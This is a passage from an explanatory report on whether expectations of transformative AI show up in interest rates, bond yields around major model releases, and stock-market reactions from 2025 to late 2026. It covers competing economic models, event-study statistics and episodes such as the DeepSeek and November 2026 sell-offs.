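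**Unequal gains.** The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models of transformative AI that give opposite answers about interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI does the work that people used to do, and a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the new automated labour it controls. Households race to invest before then, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise.

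The second model gives the opposite result. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may miss out on those gains and see their wages lose value, so they save more because they expect to be poorer even as the economy grows. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks.

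Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the few who expected to become extremely rich would dominate, and their wish to spend sooner would raise rates. They added that growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting most people. Their reply works only if the expected winners borrow or sell bonds to spend some of their future wealth early, rather than keeping their money in shares and leaving everyone else to set bond prices.

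**Saving by the rich.** Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, starts from the observation that wealthy people save a larger share of what they have. AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, so total saving goes up. In the model's long run, the interest rate is

ρ ÷ (1 + θW),

where W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire to hold wealth. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from zero to 1, the rate halves to 2%.

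Andrews and Farboodi list this "savings glut" among the possible reasons for falling yields, but in the model, rates fall only after the investment boom is over. During the boom, companies compete for money to build data centres, which raises the rate. If investors lose their enthusiasm before companies have built enough, the economy returns to where it began and never reaches the lower long-run rate. A 30-year bond spans both periods, so the model's prediction for its yield depends on how long the boom lasts.

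In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in The Two Cents, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that AI makes US government bonds safer. They use Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, while mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health programmes, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending.

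They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of annual growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. The article gives two figures for the resulting fall in yields, 70 and 101 basis points. The calculation allows for real rates rising as fast as growth in the long run. Without that rise, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. They therefore accept the Ramsey effect but argue that the improvement in the government's finances outweighs it.

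One weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is that Congress might give the money away. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Another problem is that insurance against a US default should get cheaper when the debt becomes safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in its price around model releases. That insurance covered only five years, but yields on five-year bonds had fallen too.

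**Better things to buy.** Growth can mean more of the same goods or new ones. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, which the economist Tyler Cowen posted on his blog, Decker argues that if quality improves enough, a dollar will buy more happiness in the future than it does today. Someone who expected a treatment that added 20 healthy years to go on sale in 2045 would have a strong reason to save for it. The value of an extra dollar would no longer fall as people got richer, so γ in the formula could be zero or even negative.

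Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and real rates. The link could also break if people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, because growth that made everyone richer would leave them no more satisfied. Neither objection applies to the risk of extinction, which raises real rates in every type of model they examine.

**Investment demand.** Not all the additional theories predict lower rates. If AI makes data centres and machinery more profitable, companies will borrow more to build them, and the competition for loans will raise rates. Some central bankers expect AI to push rates up, either for this reason or because households see less need to save. Companies could also wait to see which investments pay off, and borrow less in the meantime.

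### Real rates in 2026

Real rates are now much higher than when Chow and colleagues first wrote. On 23 November 2026 the real yield was 2.58% on five-year TIPS, 2.78% on ten-year TIPS and 3.19% on 30-year TIPS, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. The 30-year yield is about twice its level at the end of 2022. The ten-year yield is still well below its record of 4.41%, set in January 2000.

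Much of the increase came in the second half of the year. The ten-year real yield climbed from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 30-year real yield had averaged 2.62% in March, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). One topic of the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded at the end of that month, was why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

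The worked example's method gives a rough upper limit on how much of the rise in yields AI expectations could explain. If nothing else had changed since 2022, the rise in the 30-year yield from 1.6% to 3.19% would match an increase of a little under 40 percentage points in the probability of explosive growth starting in ten years. But much else has changed, and most explanations investors offer have little to do with transformative AI.

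**Inflation and the Federal Reserve.** Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, and investors expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its interest rate on 9 December, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). TIPS compensate their owners for inflation, so inflation affects their yields mainly by leading the central bank to raise rates. At an auction of ten-year TIPS on 19 November, the real yield was 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002. The gap between this yield and the ordinary ten-year yield implied that inflation would average only 2.15% over the ten years. David Enna, who writes about TIPS, thinks inflation is very unlikely to be that low and attributes the figure to that week's market turmoil. If he is right, the real yield was also temporarily too high.

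**Government borrowing.** The federal deficit is almost $2 trillion a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, and the Treasury has to find buyers for the bonds that pay for it. In August it tried to hold long-term yields down by doubling its purchases of its own long-term bonds, which briefly lowered 30-year yields by about 9 basis points. But the next day, a 30-year TIPS auction had the highest real yield of any since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

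**Data-centre borrowing.** AI companies are competing with the government for lenders. In the first seven months of 2026, American companies with good credit ratings issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds, about 27% above the previous year's pace. Market strategist Ed Yardeni argues in Fortune (2026) that demand for AI bonds has been so strong that the companies barely had to offer higher yields than usual relative to government bonds. The Treasury has had to pay more instead, he argues, because money that goes into corporate bonds can't go into government bonds. Analysts quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2026) partly blamed AI construction for a sell-off in May that took ordinary 30-year yields to their highest level since 2007. One compared the spending, at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, to a federal stimulus package.

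Others think this effect is small. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that many bonds issued by the big cloud companies now pay a more normal premium over government bonds. That makes them less of a substitute for government debt, which weakens Yardeni's explanation. In PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, Karoui attributes the rise in long-term yields since late February far more to changing policy expectations than to AI, and expects the effect of AI borrowing to build over years.

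Government borrowing costs have also been rising in most of the other G7 countries, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). This suggests that causes specific to the United States, such as its deficit or worries about the Federal Reserve's independence, only partly explain the rise in US borrowing costs. Theories about AI fit this pattern more easily, because investors can move money between countries and explosive growth would not be limited to the United States.

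AI is raising real rates to some extent, because borrowing to build data centres adds to investment demand. But the lenders only need to believe that a few very large companies will repay them, which doesn't require expecting 30% growth or extinction at any time in the next 30 years.

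## How have bond yields moved around new model releases?

Long-term US government bond yields have fallen, on average, by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of major new models. The basic theory predicts a rise, because news that AI is advancing should make investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Most of the evidence comes from Andrews and Farboodi. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. A fall this large would be unlikely by chance, but the result weakens under stricter tests. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models.

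### How far yields fell

Andrews and Farboodi studied Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because these developers most often had a model near the top of Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They counted only major updates to each developer's main series, such as Claude or GPT. They used yields for bonds that make a single payment at maturity, covering both ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS).

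They first took a simple average across the releases. Yields at some maturities were more than 10 basis points lower 30 trading days (about six weeks) after a release than 30 trading days before it. A fall of that size raises the price of a 30-year bond by about 3%. Yields followed their usual course until 10 to 15 trading days before a release, then fell and stayed lower for weeks.

Two other groups have found similar falls. The Two Cents, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, found that around 17 releases the ten-year Treasury yield fell 6.6 basis points over three days and 9 over fifteen. PIMCO looked at the real interest rate that investors can lock in today for a five-year loan starting in five years. From January 2023 that rate rose by about 100 basis points overall, but it fell by a net total of about 100 on the 43 days when a leading developer or China's DeepSeek released a significant model,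 an average of about 2.3 per day.

Because these windows are short, events weeks away from a release are a less likely explanation for the fall in yields. But the three analyses don't independently confirm one another, because they use many of the same releases and the same bond market. A coincidence of timing that skewed one result could also skew the others.

### Separating releases that came close together

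Simple averaging goes wrong when releases are only days apart, because it counts the same movement in yields several times. Andrews and Farboodi therefore adopted a regression that Björkegren had used. It explains each day's change in a yield by how far that day was from nearby releases:

change in yield on day t = sum of αⱼ for every release that came j trading days earlier + noise.

Negative values of j are days before the release. With a window of 30 days on each side, j runs from −30 to 30, so there are 61 values of α to estimate. For example, Friday 8 August 2025 came 22 trading days after Grok 4, three after Claude Opus 4.1 and one after GPT-5, so the regression models that day's change in the yield as α₂₂ + α₃ + α₁ plus noise. It estimates the values of α that best fit all the days at once. Their sum is the total change in the yield around a typical release.

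### Random dates and shifted dates

Andrews and Farboodi repeated the regression with random dates to see how often chance alone would produce such a fall. This gave a p-value, the probability of a movement at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. For the ten-year Treasury yield, the p-value was below 0.01 with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release and 0.04 with a window of 30. Both are below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

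They tested seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities, which gave them 12 chances of a lucky result. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme of the 12 estimates with the most extreme of the 12 in each random run. The corrected p-values were 0.039 for the 15-day window and 0.132 for the 30-day window.

Random dates also don't account for the possibility that releases come in bunches because developers react to one another. Andrews and Farboodi ran another test that keeps the real spacing between releases. They held the release dates fixed, shifted the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, and reran the regression for each shift, to see whether the real alignment gives a bigger fall in yields than almost all the shifted ones. The test needs 199 trading days of yields after the last release, so they dropped every release after 7 July 2025,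 leaving 22 dates.

The table gives the corrected p-values for all the releases and for two groups that the next part explains.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted dates, 15 days | Shifted dates, 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
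| 13 after which they expected it later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Testing two windows makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant result by chance. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value allows for this. For all 30 releases, the doubled p-value is 0.078 under random dates, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level, and 0.160 under shifted dates. For the 17 releases in the second row, the doubled p-values are 0.014 and 0.060.

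### Good news lowered yields

A release can disappoint, so averaging all 30 may mix good news about AI with bad. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive moved earlier or later between 15 trading days before each release and 15 after. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. Around the other 13, yields changed little more than they would have around random dates.

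Yields fell around the releases that made general AI look closer, so disappointment with new models is an unlikely explanation. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought growth expectations might rise, and that the direction of the move in yields was "very, very surprising". Several theories could reconcile faster AI progress with lower yields. For example, people who fear for their jobs may save more, or government finances may become safer.

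A significant fall in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, since an estimate from 13 releases is noisy. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ranked the 30 releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and again by how far yields moved. The correlation between the rankings would be 1 if they matched exactly and near zero if they were unrelated. For ten-year TIPS it was 0.61 over the 15-day window, so releases that brought the date forward tended to be followed by larger falls in yields. The corrected p-value across all the bonds was 0.003. Over 30 days the correlation was only 0.22, and the corrected p-value was 0.441.

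The theories don't explain why yields didn't rise when the Metaculus date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases carried some good news. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI with human-level intelligence will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. But the forecast had reached 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023. This is weak evidence for an explanation that has to cover all three years.

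The sorting of releases also depends on which forecasting question researchers choose. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi looked at two Metaculus forecasts around releases in 2023 and 2024. The forecast date for "weakly general" AI, which has easier criteria, moved earlier around the median release, while the date for the stricter question showed no clear change. The 2026 paper sorts releases by the stricter question.

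### What a fall of this size would mean

Andrews and Farboodi used a model much like the previous section's Ramsey rule, r = ρ + δ + γg, to translate the fall into changes in belief. They calculated the real interest rate for years more than ten years ahead from TIPS prices. On average, that rate fell by 0.098 percentage points around a release, relative to other dates.

If expected growth accounts for the whole fall and γ is 2, expected consumption growth must have dropped by 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 points a year. If growth expectations didn't change, the yearly chance of either extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters must have dropped by 0.098 points. Those two outcomes have the same effect on bonds. A mix of lower expected growth and a lower chance of these outcomes would also fit.

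Uncertainty about growth compounds, so an increase in it would have lowered rates more for distant years than for near ones. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates fell by about the same amount across years 11 to 20, which is why uncertainty plays little part in their model.

They could also test whether a lower chance of an extreme outcome explains the whole fall in yields. Such an outcome would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. Ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS at maturities of nine years and longer, though the difference was only marginally significant. Part of the fall must therefore have another cause, and the most direct reading is that investors came to expect lower long-run inflation.

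The sizes become hard to believe when added up. Thirty releases would have lowered expected consumption growth by 1.47 points a year, when growth of about 2% is normal. The alternative is a drop of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Investors could only have revised the chance down by that much if they had started at 2.93% a year or more. From the tenth year on, that would amount to

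1 − (1 − 0.0293)²⁰ ≈ 45%

over the next two decades. It is hard to square with a 30-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, since a 2.93% yearly chance would add 2.93 points to the yield by itself in the later years. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large.

The estimate has also changed considerably between versions of the paper. The first draft, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), reported that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average and that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome dropped by 0.132 points. Two months later, Andrews and Farboodi put the drop at 0.208 points and explained that a previous version had mistakenly used figures from a longer sample. Both drafts covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and used ordinary Treasury yields with maturities of up to ten years. The 2026 figure of 0.098 uses TIPS, longer maturities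 and twice as many release dates. The sign has stayed the same across versions, but the size depends heavily on the method.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these falls in yields about what investors believe. A September 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the abstract of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and answered the question in the paper's title with one word, "No". Andrews and Farboodi read the falls as a sign that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because government bonds have no direct link to AI companies. Both readings can be partly right, since investors who become less convinced of transformative AI must have given it some chance beforehand. But if one of the other theories is correct, yields could fall while investors become more convinced, and bond yields alone cannot show which of these happened.

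### Open-weight models had the opposite effect

Almost all the models in these samples are closed. Björkegren started from the 2025 sample of Andrews and Farboodi, in which only DeepSeek's models were open-weight, and added releases from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, open models from Google and OpenAI, and two newer closed models, Grok 4 and GPT-5. His sample has 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed.

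Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the median closed release, over a window of 15 trading days on each side, and rose by roughly the same amount around the median open-weight release. Across all 47 releases, the net effect was about zero. The regression gives a similar split: by 15 trading days after release, the 30-year yield had fallen by 17.6 basis points relative to its trend for closed models and risen by 12.8 for open ones. TIPS yields moved in the same directions, by about half as much.

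The fall around closed releases is better established than the rise around open ones. For the 30-year yield, the p-values were 0.01 or lower for the fall and between 0.04 and 0.08 for the rise. When Björkegren compared the median changes with those around random dates, most of the rise lay within the range that chance would produce. The p-values may also be slightly too small, because in simulations with random dates, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 91% to 92% of the time.

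Open-weight models tend to be further from the frontier, and many come from China. Björkegren checked whether these facts could explain the split and found that the strongest difference was by licensing, with no consistent difference by a model's Arena score, its distance from the best model at the time, or whether a Chinese company had made it.

Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. The samples differ in ways that could matter:

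- **Kinds of model.** Nearly half of Björkegren's releases are open-weight, and the main 2026 sample has only closed flagship models. If good news lowers yields around closed releases and raises them around open ones, the effects cancel when both kinds are in the same group. Björkegren's estimates point that way, but they are extremely imprecise.
- **Period.** Björkegren's list stops at GPT-5. The 2026 sample runs four months longer and adds five dates.
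- **Dating.** Björkegren puts Google's Gemini 2.0 at 11 December 2024 and xAI's Grok 1.5 at 28 March 2024. The 2026 list has them on 30 January 2025 and 15 May 2024, which moves each of them into a different stretch of the bond market.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models and Anthropic released the closed Claude Opus 4.1. That day counts as an open release in one study and a closed release in the other, even though the yield movement was the same.

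Andrews and Farboodi partly tested the difference by adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, bringing their sample to 44 dates. Yields still fell around releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier, but the result was less statistically significant. They did not split this larger sample by licence.

Investors could have plausible reasons to care about the licence. Open models let many more firms build their own systems, and those firms may borrow to do it, which would raise yields. Investors may also expect open models to bring more growth or more danger. But open and closed models use similar technology, so a general effect of AI progress on expected growth cannot explain why yields moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of release. The two kinds of release may also have coincided by chance with different movements in the bond market.

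### Leaks

Yields began to fall before the models came out, most likely because information had leaked. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, for instance, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and rumours spread more widely. Bets on GPT-5's release date on the prediction market Polymarket began to shift about four days before the release, and Björkegren notes that information about the model's abilities had been coming out gradually for months.

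In Björkegren's regression, the 30-year yield had already fallen 9 basis points by five trading days before a closed release and 12.2 by the day before, so more than two-thirds of the eventual fall came before the public could use the model. Leaks could explain this only if information held by a small number of testers and rumour-followers moved one of the most heavily traded markets in the world. An unrelated cause that happened to come slightly before the releases would produce the same pattern.

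Andrews and Farboodi argue that leaks outside the window would make the measured effect too small. That is true if yields respond to AI news, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Bank failures and the Federal Reserve

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1, and its failure alone could have lowered yields. Leaving out the 14 March release date doesn't fully remove the problem, because the longer window for Google's chatbot Bard, announced on 6 February, runs for 30 trading days to 21 March and also includes the bank failure.

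Andrews and Farboodi re-estimated their results leaving out each date in turn, then every pair and every set of three. Leaving out any one date made little difference. When they left out two or three, yields still fell around the releases that made general AI look closer, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

The end of 2023 also complicates the comparison, though less obviously. The ten-year Treasury yield climbed to about 5% in October and dropped below 4% by late December, as investors came to expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. xAI announced Grok 1 on 3 November, Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on 21 November and Google released Gemini 1.0 on 6 December, so half of the six release dates in 2023 came during this one large fall in yields. The French developer Mistral had released its open-weight Mistral 7B on 27 September, while yields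 were still climbing. The timing of these releases can explain the different yield moves around them, without any effect from the models' licences.

Shifting the yields gives higher p-values than using random dates. This may be partly because shifting keeps the real spacing between these releases, but that test also uses fewer releases. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi found larger falls in yields around releases in 2023 than in 2024. The evidence for 2024 was only marginally significant and faded at longer horizons.

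### Crowded dates in 2025

The first versions of the paper stopped at the end of 2024 because tariff announcements and other changes in American economic policy disturbed markets in 2025. The 2026 version includes 2025, and more than half of its release dates fall in that year. GPT-4.1, for example, was released on 14 April, 12 days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

Andrews and Farboodi ran the regression separately for releases through 2023, in 2024 and in 2025. In each period, yields fell around the releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier, so the result doesn't depend on 2025 alone. But each period has few releases. Only three from 2024 moved the date earlier, too few to show much more than the direction of the change in yields. Around the disappointing releases, yields rose in some periods and fell in others.

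Splitting the years doesn't reduce the crowding of releases within 2025. Releases since December 2025 would be a better check, because they didn't influence the method.

### Releases that coincide with other events

Developers choose their release dates. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual conference in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 4 on the last day of Microsoft's conference a year later. If releases tend to come near events that move bond yields for other reasons, comparing yield changes around releases with those on random days is misleading.

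Andrews and Farboodi therefore took their comparison dates from calendars of Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, reports on inflation, jobs and retail sales, and government bond auctions. Long-term bond yields still fell by an unusually large amount around releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier. The fall also remained at longer maturities after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. Björkegren used the same controls and still found a significant gap between open and closed releases, though the rise in yields around open releases was harder to distinguish from the trend.

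These checks make a simple scheduling explanation unlikely. They are less able to rule out a few large coincidences, because the controls capture only some of what moves the bond market. For example, investors' expectations of the Federal Reserve can change gradually, as they did in late 2023, without a surprise in any economic report.

Andrews and Farboodi had thought yields might move more than usual around AI model releases, in either direction. In the 2025 version, they found that movements were no larger than usual but went down more often. The lack of larger movements does little to weaken the case that releases affect yields, since a shift of 10 basis points is smaller than many ordinary six-week movements and would barely change their average size. But it does leave that case entirely dependent on the direction of the movements.

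### Shares showed no systematic reaction

Andrews and Farboodi applied the same regression to share prices, where a change in investors' views of AI might be expected to show first. They used the S&P 500, the main US stock index, and Nvidia, whose chips several leading developers use. Apart from brief exceptions early in the window, both moved roughly as they did around random dates, whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers had noticed modest rises in the S&P 500 around the releases in their earlier sample, but the larger sample shows no systematic rise.

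If share prices don't react to a release, that is only weak evidence that it had no effect. Suppose a share index is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the discount rate and dividend growth, and that gap is 4%. If the discount rate falls by 10 basis points, the gap narrows to 3.9% and the index rises by 4 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ≈ 2.6%. Share prices often move by more than that in a month for unrelated reasons, and Nvidia's can do so in a day. A release might also raise expected profits at some companies and lower them at others, leaving the index unchanged.

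*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) gives some support to this last possibility. It compares the shares most sensitive to AI with the least sensitive around 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The most sensitive shares did better in windows running from the day before a release to at most five trading days after it. The effect was stronger than around 36 releases by other developers. Comparing two groups of shares removes market-wide movements, and a window of a few days lets in much less unrelated news than a 60-day one.

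Björkegren also compared how share prices moved around open and closed releases. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia and four large technology companies did worse around open releases than closed ones, which would make sense if free models threatened those companies' profits. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, and the gap for the S&P 500 shrank to about zero when the 2025 releases were included.

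## How have stock investors revised their view of AI since 2025?

Stock investors have changed their main worry about AI twice since the start of 2025. For most of that year they doubted that the models were useful enough to justify the prices of AI shares. Early in 2026 many began to fear that the models were good enough to ruin other companies, starting with software firms. By the autumn they were mostly asking who would pay for the data centres. The main US share indexes reached new records after each sell-off before November 2026.

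### DeepSeek and the cost of a good model

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many benchmarks and cost customers much less. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 3.1%.

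Investors who sold believed that developers could build frontier models with far fewer chips than American companies were ordering. Their main evidence was DeepSeek's estimate that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. The estimate, which DeepSeek had published a month before the sell-off, excluded the company's research, its earlier experiments and the cost of buying its chips. An event study covering only the first three trading days after R1's release would have missed the fall.

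Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that people use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper. If the computing needed for a task falls by 90% and customers ask for 20 times as many tasks, total demand for computing doubles. Events over the next year favoured this view. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the day after their fall and passed their January record in June, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. The largest cloud companies raised their spending plans.

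The same worry returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and a follower had again caught up cheaply.

### GPT-5 and the doubts of late 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it underwhelming. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so investors' disappointment cannot be measured directly. Doubts about AI spread over the following weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited, and an MIT research group reported that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return on their generative AI projects. Nvidia fell 3.5% on 19 August, a modest drop for the stock.

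Investors spent much of that year arguing over whether AI was a bubble, according to The Business Times' *AI has driven investors to hallucinations*, which reprints a Financial Times column. At one point in the summer they gave Nvidia's results day as much importance as the monthly US jobs report. The results kept beating expectations and the shares kept rising. This reassured people about demand for chips, but the buyers were mostly developers and cloud companies, so the results showed much less about whether those companies' customers were getting their money's worth.

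According to GlobalCapital's *The economy is now a huge VC bet* (2026), expectations for AI were still falling in late 2025. GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was almost exactly on trend, so anyone who took its reception as a sign of slowing progress was mistaken. There were also doubts about profits, which a better benchmark score could not have settled.

### Software companies and the Citrini essay

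By February 2026 investors' mood had reversed. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that within 18 months AI would match people at most professional tasks done at a computer. Anthropic had just released add-ons that let Claude do routine legal work, such as reviewing contracts, and investors sold shares in software and legal information companies. The software sell-off pulled the S&P 500 down by nearly 1%.

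GlobalCapital argues that a small change in the odds of something so consequential can justify a large change in price. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a software company will pay $5 a share next year, the payments will grow by 4% a year, and investors discount them at 8%. The share is worth

5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04) = $125.

If investors then decide that AI has a 1% chance each year of wiping out the company's profits, the effect is about the same as discounting at 9%, and the share is worth

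5 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04) = $100.

The price drops by a fifth, even though the company has a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years.

GlobalCapital found it odd that big technology companies' shares did not gain when software shares fell, and reported that most commentators thought the fall was overdone. Investors had sold whole sectors indiscriminately, including companies whose private data put them in a strong position to profit from AI. But other shares need not rise when software shares fall, because competition between AI developers can pass the benefit to customers, as it did with Kimi K3.

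Later that month a little-known firm, Citrini Research, published an essay imagining a future in which AI had caused mass unemployment and a market slump. Stocks fell again. Investors worried that mass unemployment would hurt even the companies that had saved money by replacing workers, because workers are also customers. Helen Jewell of the asset manager BlackRock thought it was "a market that does not know" if it could move 3% on a blog post.

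Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities wrote a reply that mirrored the essay and criticised it in detail. He pointed out that earlier waves of technology had neither made labour obsolete nor led to runaway growth. If AI follows that pattern, the essay is wrong, but so are the forecasts of 30% growth that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for in interest rates. But Flight's argument assumes that AI will behave like earlier technologies, which is the point in dispute.

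Labour market data have so far fit Flight's view better. US unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But an economist at ING Bank attributed the fall mostly to people leaving the workforce, and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Nine months is also a short time over which to test a scenario about the future.

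Nvidia reported another strong quarter in the week of the Citrini sell-off, but this time investors reacted little. The standard S&P 500, which gives larger companies more weight, had stalled, while the equal-weighted version was still rising. Investors were moving money out of a narrow group of AI companies into other American shares and into Europe and Asia.

### The peak in chip stocks and the October record

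Chip stocks still rose sharply in the first half of 2026. Jim Schneider, a Goldman Sachs analyst, said in September that the easy trade had been to buy whatever was in short supply, such as memory chips and optical parts. By mid-June the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had gained as much as 106.6% for the year. It then began to fall, and Kimi K3's release in July made the fall steeper.

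On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to improve their models more slowly because of the growing risk of misuse. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) reports that Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the bank Swissquote asked who would pay for the infrastructure if the race slowed, since the leases, debts and power contracts would remain.

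When trading resumed on 14 September, the chip index fell 5.9%. But Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained 2% or more, and software companies were among the best performers in the S&P 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown, but Wall Street Keeps on Buying*. In a reversal of February's pattern, investors who believed AI might advance more slowly bought the companies it threatened and sold the ones that supply it. The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%, so the index alone would have shown almost no reaction.

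The effect didn't last. The Nasdaq set a record a week later, with Intel up 12.1% and AMD up 10% that day (The Brussels Times, *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street*, 2026). President Trump had dismissed the warnings, and some investors expected competition with China to prevent a slowdown.

The Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both closed at records on 6 October 2026, at 27,599.79 and 7,818.93. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) attributes the rise partly to a small fall in bond yields, good results from Foxconn, which makes equipment for Nvidia, and a statement by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, that demand for computing still exceeded supply. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS warned that fewer companies were driving the gains. The day before, the Nasdaq had risen while chip stocks fell, which was unusual in 2026.

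### The November sell-off

By 20 November the Nasdaq had fallen about 18% from its record and the S&P 500 almost 12%, so both were in a correction, a drop of more than 10% from a recent peak. The table lists the largest moves during and after that period, with the reasons investors and reporters gave at the time.

| Date | Nasdaq | Nvidia | Reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 November | −5.5% | −9.3% | Voters had backed limits on data centres |
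| 16 November | −2.5% | −4.1% | Doubts about the return on AI spending; Nvidia's change of chief executive |
| 19 November | −2.3% | −3.3% | Expected interest-rate rises |
| 20 November | −5.3% | −13.8% | Fears of slower data-centre building and tighter export rules |
| 23 November | +6.5% | +31.5% | The return of Nvidia's chief executive |
| 4 December | −2.4% | −7.8% | OpenAI's weak revenue; a delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing |

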